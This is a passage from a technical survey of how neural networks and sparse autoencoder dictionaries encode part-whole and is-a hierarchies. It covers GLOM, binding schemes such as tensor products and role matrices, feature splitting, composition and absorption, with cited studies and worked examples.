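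Separate directions for four classes of objects seemed to work much better. This table gives the average dot products for the chat model's output vectors. Random pairs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41.

| Test pairs | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
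| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Proietti and Lenci conclude that the models encode parts of birds and parts of vehicles but no general part-whole relation. Mixing the six kinds of parthood probably doesn't explain this, since all four classes mainly involve components of objects.

The large numbers on the diagonal are weaker evidence than they look. The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so when one pair is left out, the average still includes about six others with the same vehicle. If every word had an unrelated random vector of typical length in Llama-2's 4,096 dimensions, this repetition alone would give a diagonal value of about 20. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, from an early study of is-a relations in the language model BERT. A classifier was over 90% accurate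 when its training data included one word of the pair, but below 60%, close to chance, when it included neither. Proietti and Lenci suspect that their directions mostly reflect what the wholes have in common.

A missing direction doesn't mean a missing relation, because a difference of vectors is only one way to encode a relation. Cao, Yamada and colleagues favour a bilinear score, which multiplies the two words' vectors by a learned matrix W:

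score(part, whole) = v(part)ᵀ W v(whole)

Suppose that *wing*, *bird*, *wheel* and *car* have orthogonal unit vectors. The differences *wing* − *bird* and *wheel* − *car* are then orthogonal too, so there is no common direction. But the matrix

W = v(wing)v(bird)ᵀ + v(wheel)v(car)ᵀ

gives 1 for wing and bird, 0 for wheel and bird, and 0 for bird and wing in the wrong order. This matrix is just a lookup table for two pairs, so the method means something only if it works on new words.

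Cao, Yamada and colleagues tested six relations, including part-whole in both directions, in three types of language model. They report that words asymmetrically related to a given word, such as its parts, occupy a fairly distinct region, but that the vectors reflect the logical properties of these relations only moderately well. A flat dictionary would not contain a part-whole link even if the bilinear score were perfect, because the score needs two vectors and a matrix, while a latent has one direction. Research on latents has also paid more attention to is-a relations than to part-whole relations. Diera and Scherp (*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, 2026) used SAEs to study synonyms, antonyms and both directions of the is-a relation, but not parts.

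### GLOM: one vector per level

In an image, every part has a location, so a network can record what a part belongs to by where it stores the information. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) proposes a design called GLOM that does this. GLOM addresses the problem that every image has a different tree of parts. An ordinary program can set aside memory for each node of a new tree, but a neural network can't create new neurons for the nose in a particular photograph. Earlier systems called capsule networks reserved a group of neurons for each possible type of part in each region, so their designers had to decide whether, for example, an eye and a car headlight are the same type. A shared capsule can't predict whether the whole is a face or a car, but with separate capsules the network can't reuse what the two parts have in common.

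GLOM has a column for every location in the image, and each column has one vector for every level of the hierarchy. A column over a nostril might have vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. At each step, every vector becomes a weighted average of four things:

- a prediction from the level below in the same column
- a prediction from the level above in the same column
- its own previous value
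- the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, with more weight on similar ones

The last of these pulls similar neighbours together until they form "islands" of nearly identical vectors. In a photograph of a sparrow, all locations on the bird would share a vector at a high level, and those on its wing would also share one at a lower level. The wing's island would lie inside the sparrow's island, which represents the wing as part of the sparrow. The vectors include an object's position and orientation, so two sparrows would form two islands. This would also address binding, the problem of recording which wing belongs to which bird.

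Hinton says at the start that the paper "does not describe a working system". Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) built one in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, and it matched or beat existing methods on small image-classification datasets such as CIFAR-10. But those datasets label whole images, not parts, so accuracy on them doesn't measure whether the islands match real parts.

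A network designed to learn part-whole hierarchies may not learn them, and capsule networks are an example. Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, generated images of objects made of lines, so they knew the true parts. A well-known capsule network needed more training data than an ordinary convolutional network to classify the objects. When both received information about the parts, they performed about equally well. The capsule network's main weakness was finding the parts.

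### Modern GLOM

*Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (Modi and Rawat, 2026) presents a newer system with five levels, trained on photographs of faces. A classifier at each level labels every pixel. The table shows the accuracies for one sample face and the labels the system gave one pixel in that face.

| Level | Number of classes | Accuracy | Labels for one pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
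| 1 | 11 | 91.9% | left eyebrow |
| 2 | 7 | 90.0% | eyebrows |
| 3 | 5 | 91.6% | upper face |
| 4 | 3 | 96.9% | face |
| 5 | 2 | 98.2% | face |

One face is very little evidence, and Modi and Rawat leave their quantitative results to a later paper. They also wrote the tree by hand, merging the classes of one level to make the next, and trained the five classifiers to reproduce it, so the system didn't discover this hierarchy.

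A lookup table could replace the upper levels by converting each level-1 label into its parents. Merging classes cannot make a correct label wrong, so the table would be at least 91.9% accurate at every level. The system's accuracy at level 2 was 90.0%, so on at least 1.9% of the pixels it identified the right part and then gave it the wrong parent. The tree also mixes different kinds of part-whole relation. A left eyebrow is a member of a pair of eyebrows, whereas the eyebrows are closer to components of the upper face.

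We can learn little from this about ordinary vision models, which have no separate vector for each level. Modi and Rawat mention that an earlier version of their system relied on the assumption that the layers of a transformer, the standard architecture, naturally encode part-whole hierarchies. They say this assumption proved wrong, but they don't describe a test of it.

### Parts in ordinary vision models

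There is some evidence that ordinary vision models group image patches by object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can read from the middle layers whether two patches belong to the same object, and that this information fades towards the top layers. But a model could encode this without encoding a part-whole hierarchy. For example, it could encode that two patches belong to the same sparrow without distinguishing wings from beaks.

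*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) extracts coarse parts and finer sub-parts from a vision model's features without part labels. The features evidently contain enough information to locate consistent parts, but the nesting comes from the method, which requires each sub-part to lie within a single coarse part.

Vision-language models have more trouble with parts than with whole objects. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the lack of an object-part hierarchy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the object first and then the part within it, and it outperformed 7-billion-parameter models. This shows that searching in that order helps. The result fits their explanation but doesn't establish what the other models represent internally.

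SAEs trained on vision models do not reliably pick out the image patches that belong to even a single concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes latents that leave holes inside the object they should cover, and neighbouring patches of the same region that activate different latents. If a latent fires only on the left half of a bird, it could represent the wing, or it could be a *bird* latent that fails to fire on the rest of the animal. Testing it on aircraft wings and on birds with folded wings would help to distinguish these cases, but no entry in the dictionary distinguishes them.

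## Whether a sum of features can record which part belongs to which whole

Suppose a dictionary had a perfect latent for every kind of part and every kind of whole. It could still fail to record which part belongs to which whole, because it describes each activation vector as a sum. The argument has three premises:

1. A flat dictionary describes a vector as a weighted sum of directions.
2. Each direction stands for one kind of thing or one property, such as *car*, *wheel* or *wood*, and its weight depends only on how much of it the input contains.
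3. Regrouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the total.

It follows that two inputs with the same ingredients get the same description, however the ingredients are arranged. Take a picture of a car with a wooden wheel beside a cart with a rubber wheel, and a second picture in which the wheels have changed places. If each word stands for its direction, the sums are

first picture = (car + wheel + wood) + (cart + wheel + rubber)

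second picture = (car + wheel + rubber) + (cart + wheel + wood)

Suppose one picture shows a car with a rubber wheel and a cart with a wooden wheel, and a second picture shows them with the wheels swapped. The features in each picture sum to car + cart + 2 wheel + wood + rubber. If the model's own vectors were sums of this kind, neither a probe nor the model could distinguish the two pictures.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the problem to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961 and use Christoph von der Malsburg's name for it, the "superposition catastrophe". (Here, "superposition" does not mean storing more features than a layer has dimensions.) Models do make this kind of mistake. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, recount how a vision-language model, asked about one cell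 in a grid of shapes, described "a triangle with an X inside", which combined two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when researchers supplied each cell as a separate image.

But models often answer such questions correctly, and when they do, premise 2 must be false of them. Their vectors must contain something besides one direction per ingredient. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) sort most of the proposals into those that use matrices, tensors, or references between tokens. A cruder option is to give every combination its own direction.

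### A latent for every combination

A model could have a direction for *car with a wooden wheel* that is unrelated to its directions for *car* and *wood*. The two pictures would then have different sums, and an SAE could find a latent for each combination.

Giving each combination its own direction would take too many directions. With 1,000 kinds of whole, 50 kinds of part and 20 materials, a list of the individual features needs 1,070 directions, while a list of combinations needs 1,000 × 50 × 20, or a million. Adding ten colours raises the totals to 1,080 and 10 million. Most of these combinations never occur, but a model with directions only for the combinations it had already processed would have none for a new one.

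Even latents for a whole with a particular part can leave it unclear which parts belong to the same object. On a street with two cars, the latents for *car with a wooden wheel* and *car with a red door* may both fire whether one car has both parts or each car has one. Distinguishing these cases takes a latent for every complete description of a car, and each additional property multiplies the number of descriptions.

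### Directions that depend on the role

In additive matrix binding, the model multiplies each object's vector by a different fixed matrix before adding:

r = A(car + wheel + wood) + B(cart + wheel + rubber)

Here A might stand for the left object and B for the right one. Swapping the wheels changes r by (A − B)(rubber − wood), which isn't zero unless both matrices map that difference to the same vector. For example, let *wood* be (1, 0) and *rubber* be (0, 1), and let A copy a vector into the first two of four coordinates and B into the last two. The materials then contribute (1, 0, 0, 1) to the first picture and (0, 1, 1, 0) to the second. Without the matrices, they would contribute (1, 1) to both. Real models don't have to reserve coordinates like this, because two random matrices map the same feature to nearly orthogonal directions. The extra directions do add interference.

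With m features and two roles, an ideal SAE would find 2m latents. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. One latent would fire for wood on the left object and another for wood on the right, and their directions would look no more alike than those of two unrelated latents. The dictionary would therefore record which features belong to which object, but without labelling the latents by object, and anyone who named both latents "wood" would lose that information. Interventions could also go wrong, because subtracting one direction leaves the other in place. One possible test is to look for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their echoes, which would also help to organise the list of latents.

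The scheme extends to trees. A node with children c₁ and c₂ gets the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, and the node above it combines its own children with the same matrices. The vector for a feather two levels down is therefore multiplied by two matrices on its way to the top, and their order records its path. One vector could hold a small part-whole hierarchy this way, but each position in the tree would add another transformed copy of every feature.

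This depends on how the model assigns matrices to objects. If it used one matrix for cars and another for carts, two cars would share a matrix and their parts would mix again. Greff and colleagues note this limitation in capsule networks, which reserve a place for each category.

### Tensor products

Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations in the 1980s. They bind a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If the wholes are the roles and the wheels are the fillers, the first picture becomes the matrix

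T = (wheel + wood) carᵀ + (wheel + rubber) cartᵀ

If *car* and *cart* are orthogonal unit vectors, multiplying T by *car* gives wheel + wood. In the second picture, the same multiplication gives wheel + rubber. A linear formula can therefore recover what is on the car.

The original problem recurs when the parts have properties of their own. Suppose the car has a wooden door and a rubber wheel. If the model binds door, wood, wheel and rubber directly to *car*, it gets (door + wood + wheel + rubber)carᵀ, the same result as for a car with a rubber door and a wooden wheel. To distinguish the two cars, it has to bind each material to its part and the result to the whole, which takes a product of three vectors. Even a product of two vectors with n entries has n² entries, so a network would have to compress it to fit into an ordinary activation vector.

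This scheme can turn m features into up to m² pair directions, such as *wood on a car* and *wood on a cart*. An SAE might learn the common pairs but miss the rare ones, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "dark matter".

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, built a dictionary of word-position pairs for sentences like "the actor will see the chef", using only 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They fitted a tensor product to the sentence vectors of six models. From the fit they calculated an SAE with 159 latents, one for each word in each position, such as *actor as subject* and *actor as object*. These SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average. In at least 95% of comparisons, a latent was more active on a sentence with its word in the right position than on one without.

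The list of 159 latents doesn't show that they came from just 82 word vectors and 3 position vectors. In the dictionary, *actor as subject* is no more connected to *actor as object* than to *chef as object*. A flat dictionary can therefore contain bindings without showing the structure that produced them.

### Leaving the grouping to positions

A transformer has a vector for every token or image patch, so it doesn't have to represent the whole scene as one sum. A patch on the car's wheel can have *car*, *wheel* and *wood* active, while a patch on the cart's wheel has *cart*, *wheel* and *rubber*. A dictionary applied to each patch separately can then distinguish the two pictures without any special mechanism. This is not enough when two cars are side by side, because *car* is active for both wheels and doesn't identify which car each belongs to.

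Models can also link tokens explicitly. In a pointer scheme, one token's vector contains the position of another. In an identifier scheme, two tokens belong together if a projection P maps their vectors to nearly the same value (Pt₁ ≈ Pt₂). That value could be effectively random in each text, as long as different objects get different values. An SAE would then have no stable pattern to learn, and a latent that responded to one value would mean something different in the next text.

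A model may use several schemes at once. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways a language model can retrieve an item from a group mentioned earlier: by the group's place in the sequence, by another word in the same group, or by a direct pointer to the item.

### What language models appear to do

The most extensive evidence for tensor-like binding comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence or list from the vector at the full stop that follows it, which encodes much of the preceding text. They then approximated that vector with a formula that uses only the words and their positions, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where the f are word vectors, the r are position vectors and ⊗ is the tensor product. Given the formula's output instead of the real vector, the decoder reconstructed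 the text about as well or better in all seven language models tested.

A formula like this could succeed by memorising an unrelated direction for each combination, so the test used word-position pairs withheld from the fitting. If the model stored pairs as unrelated directions, the formula would place the withheld words correctly only by chance, which is one time in six with three words and three empty places. It did much better than that for all seven models. The test also worked for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on five tasks in logic, code and grammar, but not on a sixth in arithmetic. This is good evidence that these models don't just store each combination as an unrelated direction, though they may have such directions as well.

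The researchers also edited GPT-OSS's vectors. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted *polite* in its old position and added it in the new one, and the model answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time on average.

The matrix scheme would pass these tests as well as tensor products do, because for a fixed set of roles, multiplying by a role vector and then by W is the same as multiplying by one matrix per role. The researchers chose the roles in advance, and all of them were places in lists, sentences, sums and programs. The tests didn't cover part-whole relations such as which wheel is on which vehicle. The fitted formulas also didn't build products of products, which a chain from feather to wing to bird would need.

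Bolik and colleagues concluded that SAE latents don't combine as a simple union, even when there is only one object. They compared the latents active on the noun in "This is a shovel" with those active on it after adding adjectives such as "yellow", using 200 sequences of up to five adjectives. In a simple union, all the noun's original latents would stay active and a few new ones would be added, but some of the original latents were no longer active. Role-dependent directions would fit this result, but an ordinary dictionary with overly specific latents could also produce it.

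### Testing whether two patches belong together

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* tested the grouping directly in vision models. It trained probes on pairs of patches from photographs with labelled objects to decide from the two activation vectors whether both patches were on the same object. The best probe on DINOv2-Large, a vision model trained without labels, was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different".

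A linear probe can't do this well, for a simple reason. It gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If car patches score p and cart patches score q, two car patches total 2p, two cart patches total 2q, and a mixed pair totals p + q. The mixed total always lies between the other two, so no threshold can separate matching pairs from mixed ones. The best probe instead projects both vectors into a small subspace and multiplies the results:

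score = (W₁x)·(W₂y) + b

This is close to the comparison that the identifier scheme requires. It also resembles the computation in the model's attention layers that determines how much one patch draws on another.

The result depended on how the model was trained. The same kind of probe reached 84.2% on a model trained with image labels and 82.9% on CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, which learned to fill in missing patches. Since all these models are vision transformers, the architecture alone doesn't guarantee the grouping.

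To see whether the information matters, the researchers shuffled the part of each vector that the probe uses among the patches of an image. A score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing that part with the average for the patch's true object raised the outlining score to 37.0%. This improvement is more convincing than the effects of shuffling, which could also damage other information in that part of the vector. The paper doesn't claim to show that binding causes good performance.

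Knowing which patches belong to the same object is less than knowing a part-whole hierarchy, but it would be enough for the car and cart example, which only requires matching each material to its vehicle.

### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues measure how much of the grouping survives in a representation Z. Let F record which features are in a scene and O which objects, where an object is a particular combination of features. The binding information is

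I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H is uncertainty in bits, so this is how much Z reduces the uncertainty about the objects. Subtracting I(F; Z) removes what the features alone would explain. If the two pictures of the car and cart are equally likely, F is the same for both, H(O) is one bit, and the plain sum contains none of it.

The main test compared DINOv2-Large's summary token, a single vector for the whole image, with its patch vectors on images of 18 coloured shapes. Each image had six colours and six shapes but only half of the 36 possible combinations, so knowing the colours and shapes still left undetermined about 33 of the 40 bits needed to specify which coloured shapes were present.

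| Vectors | Probe | Binding information recovered | Share recovered beyond features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary token | linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The 0.8% figure is a problem for dictionaries. A ReLU latent is a linear score with a threshold, so a single latent on the summary token might detect *red* or *square* but would struggle to detect a red square as such. The figure is also evidence against a simple tensor product in this vector. With only 64 pairs of colour and shape, a tensor product could have given each pair an independent direction, which a linear probe could then have read.

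The 92.2% is less impressive than it looks. The shapes didn't overlap, and when an object was present, the probe's attention was almost always highest on one of that object's patches. To find a red square, the probe only had to find a patch that was both red and square. The original pixels also contain all the binding information. Huang and colleagues note that their probes measure what someone can decode, which the model may not use.

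### Letting neighbouring patches share a code

Patch positions contain much of the information about which parts belong together, but ordinary SAE training ignores them. The loss adds up a separate error and sparsity penalty for each patch, so rearranging the patches doesn't change it. It therefore doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole bird over one that covers scattered pieces of it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* identifies this as one reason why latents leave holes in objects. Real patches aren't independent, since a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than other patches from the same image do.

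The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code for patch i into a smooth part sᵢ and a local part rᵢ. The encoder estimates sᵢ from the neighbouring patches without looking at patch i, subtracts what this explains, and encodes the remainder as rᵢ. For every pair of neighbours i and j, the loss includes a term proportional to

‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

which rewards neighbours for having similar smooth codes and different local ones. A further penalty keeps the local codes from growing without limit.

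On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in every matched comparison for three of the four SAE types, and in 85% of comparisons for the ReLU type. On DINOv2 vectors with the TopK rule, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of the best latent for each labelled class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. A measure of how closely the codes follow region outlines rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

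Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail, where the paper argues that concepts are not found. That may be true of grass and ceilings, but the local code is supposed to capture parts, which are likely to be small. A beak or a distant wheel can be as small as a patch.

Smoothing helps a *bird* latent cover the whole bird, but it doesn't separate two sparrows that touch. The same latent is active on both, and the loss is lower when it stays active across the border between them.

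In language, too, the grouping seems to extend beyond single tokens. When McCoy and colleagues replaced one word with another in GPT-OSS, editing only that word's own vectors worked almost as well as editing every token that contained a trace of it. The same local edit worked much less well when they moved a word to a different position. A dictionary applied token by token can therefore list a car, a cart, two wheels, wood and rubber without showing which wheel is on the car. That information may be spread across several tokens, or lie in a direction whose latent someone has labelled "wood".

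## Feature splitting, where one broad concept becomes many narrow latents

Whether a dictionary has a latent for *bird* depends partly on its size. A small dictionary may have one latent that fires on every bird, while a larger one for the same model may have latents for sparrows, eagles and owls but none for birds in general. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary.

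Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same one-layer language model. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. In the middle dictionary, one base64 latent fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

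The narrower latents also matched differences in the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing made words like "denominator" more likely. In the largest, a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. So at least some splits follow distinctions in the model itself.

### Why larger dictionaries split concepts

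*Bird* is not a special case. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation marks can break up into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation as a whole. A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose a model encodes *punctuation* with strength 3 on one axis and gives each of the three marks an axis of its own with strength 1. A comma is then (3, 1, 0, 0), a period (3, 0, 1, 0) and a question mark (3, 0, 0, 1). If the marks are equally common, three possible dictionaries compare as follows, with λ = 0.1 as before:

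| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | L0 | Sum of strengths | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| punctuation | 0.67 | 1 | 3.06 | 0.97 |
| punctuation, comma, period, question mark | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| comma, period, question mark | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

With only one latent for the three marks, the dictionary can at best reconstruct their average. Giving each mark its own latent removes the error without raising the L0. Adding a general latent to these three would not improve reconstruction and would make two latents active on every mark, so the fourth latent in a four-latent dictionary is better used for something else.

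The sum of strengths falls because a single latent pointing straight at an input can rebuild it with less total strength than two latents with different directions. Dorrell (2026) extends this argument to unlimited latents in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. The standard loss then has an optimum with one latent per input, although inputs in the same direction from the constant offset can share a latent and inputs very close to the offset need none. This optimum is a much larger version of the lookup dictionary from the earlier toy model. It counts against a conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features".

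Dorrell also proves that parents and children are unstable in dictionaries of ordinary size. Let z be the strength of the *sparrow* latent, m its average over all inputs, and θ the angle between the *sparrow* and *bird* directions. If the dictionary is optimal, then −cos θ must lie within the range of values that

(z − m)/m

takes on the inputs where the *bird* latent is off. If both latents fire exactly when they should, z is always zero on those inputs, because there are no sparrows among them. The expression is then always −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two latents must have the same direction. A faithful parent and a faithful child therefore can't coexist as separate latents. *Sparrow* and *eagle* can, because the *sparrow* latent is sometimes on and sometimes off when the *eagle* latent is off.

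Splitting is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy, since the loss would break one up anyway. In a dictionary for GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, Dorrell found no violations of the condition among 14 million pairs of latents. That agrees with the theory but rules out little more than perfect nesting, because a single input on which the child fires without the parent is usually enough to satisfy the condition. The proof also covers only the penalty on summed strengths, although the TopK rule creates similar pressure by limiting how many latents can be active.

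A dictionary with a better loss doesn't necessarily capture better concepts, either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary of two latents. The survey recommends testing whether split latents play different causal roles in the model.

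### Counting splits

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, count splits with a linear probe limited to k latents. They fit a probe to all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. Then they fit a new probe to those k alone. If allowing one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count a split. They chose this threshold after looking at clear cases, in which the score rose by 0.05–0.1.

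The test concepts were the first letters of tokens. In one dictionary from Gemma Scope, a collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, two latents fired on tokens that begin with L, one for lower-case l and the other for upper-case L. A probe using both latents did clearly better than a probe using either one, but for the letter N a second latent made little difference. Across dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splits were more frequent at lower L0, as expected if sparsity causes them.

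The threshold means the method misses some splits. If one latent covers 95% of a concept without false alarms, its F1 is already 0.974, so a second latent for the remaining 5% can't raise it by the required 0.03. The method also misses very fine splits. If a dictionary divides *bird* evenly among 100 perfect species latents, each additional latent raises the F1 by less than 0.02, so the method counts no split. The best single latent's very low F1 would reveal the problem, so the count is most useful alongside that score.

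### Composition: "blue square" and "Einstein"

A large dictionary can also combine unrelated properties into a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that encodes three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations over the six simpler properties.

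In feature splitting, a narrower latent covers part of one broader concept, as *comma* does with *punctuation*. In feature composition, a latent combines two parent concepts, as *blue square* combines *blue* and *square*, and neither parent implies the other. Someone who looked only at blue things would see *blue* split into *blue square*, *blue circle* and *blue triangle*, so they would need to compare the latent with both parents to recognise composition. Bricken and colleagues observed both processes together. Latents at one dictionary size split and merged to form those at the next, which produces a more complicated structure than a tree.

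Leask and colleagues looked for fused latents in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE rebuilt each latent's direction from a set of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per latent on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

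The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. To check whether the parts made sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary. Replacing their directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

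The results are good evidence that many latents share components, but they don't show that those components are the real units. The unexplained 45% of the variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from another famous German scientist. The decomposition also mixes several relations, since "scientist" is a category Einstein belongs to, Germany and electricity are only associated with him, and the capital E is part of his name. A meta-SAE produces another flat list, and a person still has to work out which of its entries are parents.

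### What happens when the meaning changes slightly

Combining concepts would make a dictionary's output unstable if, for example, adding "yellow" to "shovel" replaced the *shovel* latent with one for *yellow shovel*. When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns, typically 20–60% of the latents active on the noun alone switched off, and adding more adjectives switched off more. The pattern was broadly similar across Gemma, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models of up to 27 billion parameters.

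Sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all the expected latents in artificial data made by adding independent features together. So the losses aren't inevitable with SAEs, unless they use the TopK rule, which makes every newly active latent displace another.

Bolik and colleagues don't settle on one cause. In the middle layers of a small Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. Most of these latents had faded to around zero on the noun itself, which suggests that nothing was strongly suppressing them. Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because dictionaries designed to reduce it showed similar trends. Lost latents were also slightly harder to explain automatically than those that stayed, so some may never have been clean *shovel*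 latents. Composition is consistent with the losses, but they didn't test whether the newly active latents were fused ones.

For someone comparing two lists of active latents, the size of the change matters more than its cause. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but half or more of the latents active for "shovel" can disappear when "yellow" is added. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that its concept no longer applies.

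### Is there a right dictionary size?

If splitting eventually stopped, one could use the dictionary at which it stopped. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be broken down further. The meta-SAE results count against atomicity. For completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same sparsity penalty. Five of them show the trend:

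| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

As the dictionaries grew, the error kept falling but the L0 didn't, because larger dictionaries learn new concepts as well as splitting existing ones to become sparser. The researchers tested latents from larger dictionaries by moving them into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. Latents whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error, so the researchers counted them as novel. Adding more similar latents usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. When the researchers instead used these to replace the similar latents already in the smaller dictionary, the L0 almost always fell.

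Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close relative among the 768 in the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". Between dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a close relative, so the results were fairly repeatable at a fixed size. The researchers conclude that no single size gives a canonical set of latents, and they advise trying several sizes for the task at hand. Their evidence comes from only two models, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

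A newer method may avoid endless splitting. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. For each input, the method marks the few components that the model needs, and the model must still work when any combination of the others is removed or left in. Many narrow copies of one component would fail this test, because the unneeded copies, if left in, would together produce an output that was too large and pointed the wrong way.

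On a language model with 67 million parameters, the method used 6,500–7,000 components whether its capacity was half or four times the standard amount. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This suggests that much of their splitting comes from the transcoders rather than from the model. But a stable number of components doesn't establish a hierarchy. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test whether general and specific concepts both remain as components, and their components aren't features in the sense of properties of the input.

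### Harmless change of detail, or a loss?

Splitting does little harm if people can choose the level of detail by choosing the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary can summarize a model's features and larger ones can be used for closer study. Chanin and colleagues don't think the two L latents are necessarily a problem, because both are easy to find and some tasks need the distinction. To detect birds, someone can combine the latents for sparrows, eagles and every other species, if the list is complete.

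However, a dictionary size that suits bird concepts may not suit punctuation. When Leask and colleagues tested the best single latent on eight classification datasets, the effect of dictionary size was irregular and varied by dataset. Small dictionaries aren't reliable summaries either, since they lack some concepts and can merge correlated features into one latent, an error that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls hedging. Bricken and colleagues suspect that a similar error produces latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. In their larger dictionaries, these split into separate latents for P in different contexts, which made more sense as features of the model.

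The link between levels is harder to replace. One could run a small and a large dictionary on the same texts and use activation coverage to match *sparrow* in the large one with *bird* in the small one. But many latents in the larger dictionary have no close match in the smaller one, some have several, and coverage can't show whether the narrower concept is a kind of the broader one or a part of it. Although splitting is tolerable for detecting a known concept, it therefore hinders the recovery of is-a relations, because the dictionary that has *sparrow* may have no *bird* to connect it to.

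## Feature absorption, where a general latent stops firing when a specific one fires

A dictionary can have latents for both *bird* and *sparrow* and still fail to connect them, because the usual training objective rewards turning the *bird* latent off whenever a sparrow appears. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It is harder to notice than splitting, where the larger dictionary has no *bird* latent at all, because the *bird* latent still exists, fires only on birds, and misses only a few kinds.

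### Why absorption lowers the loss

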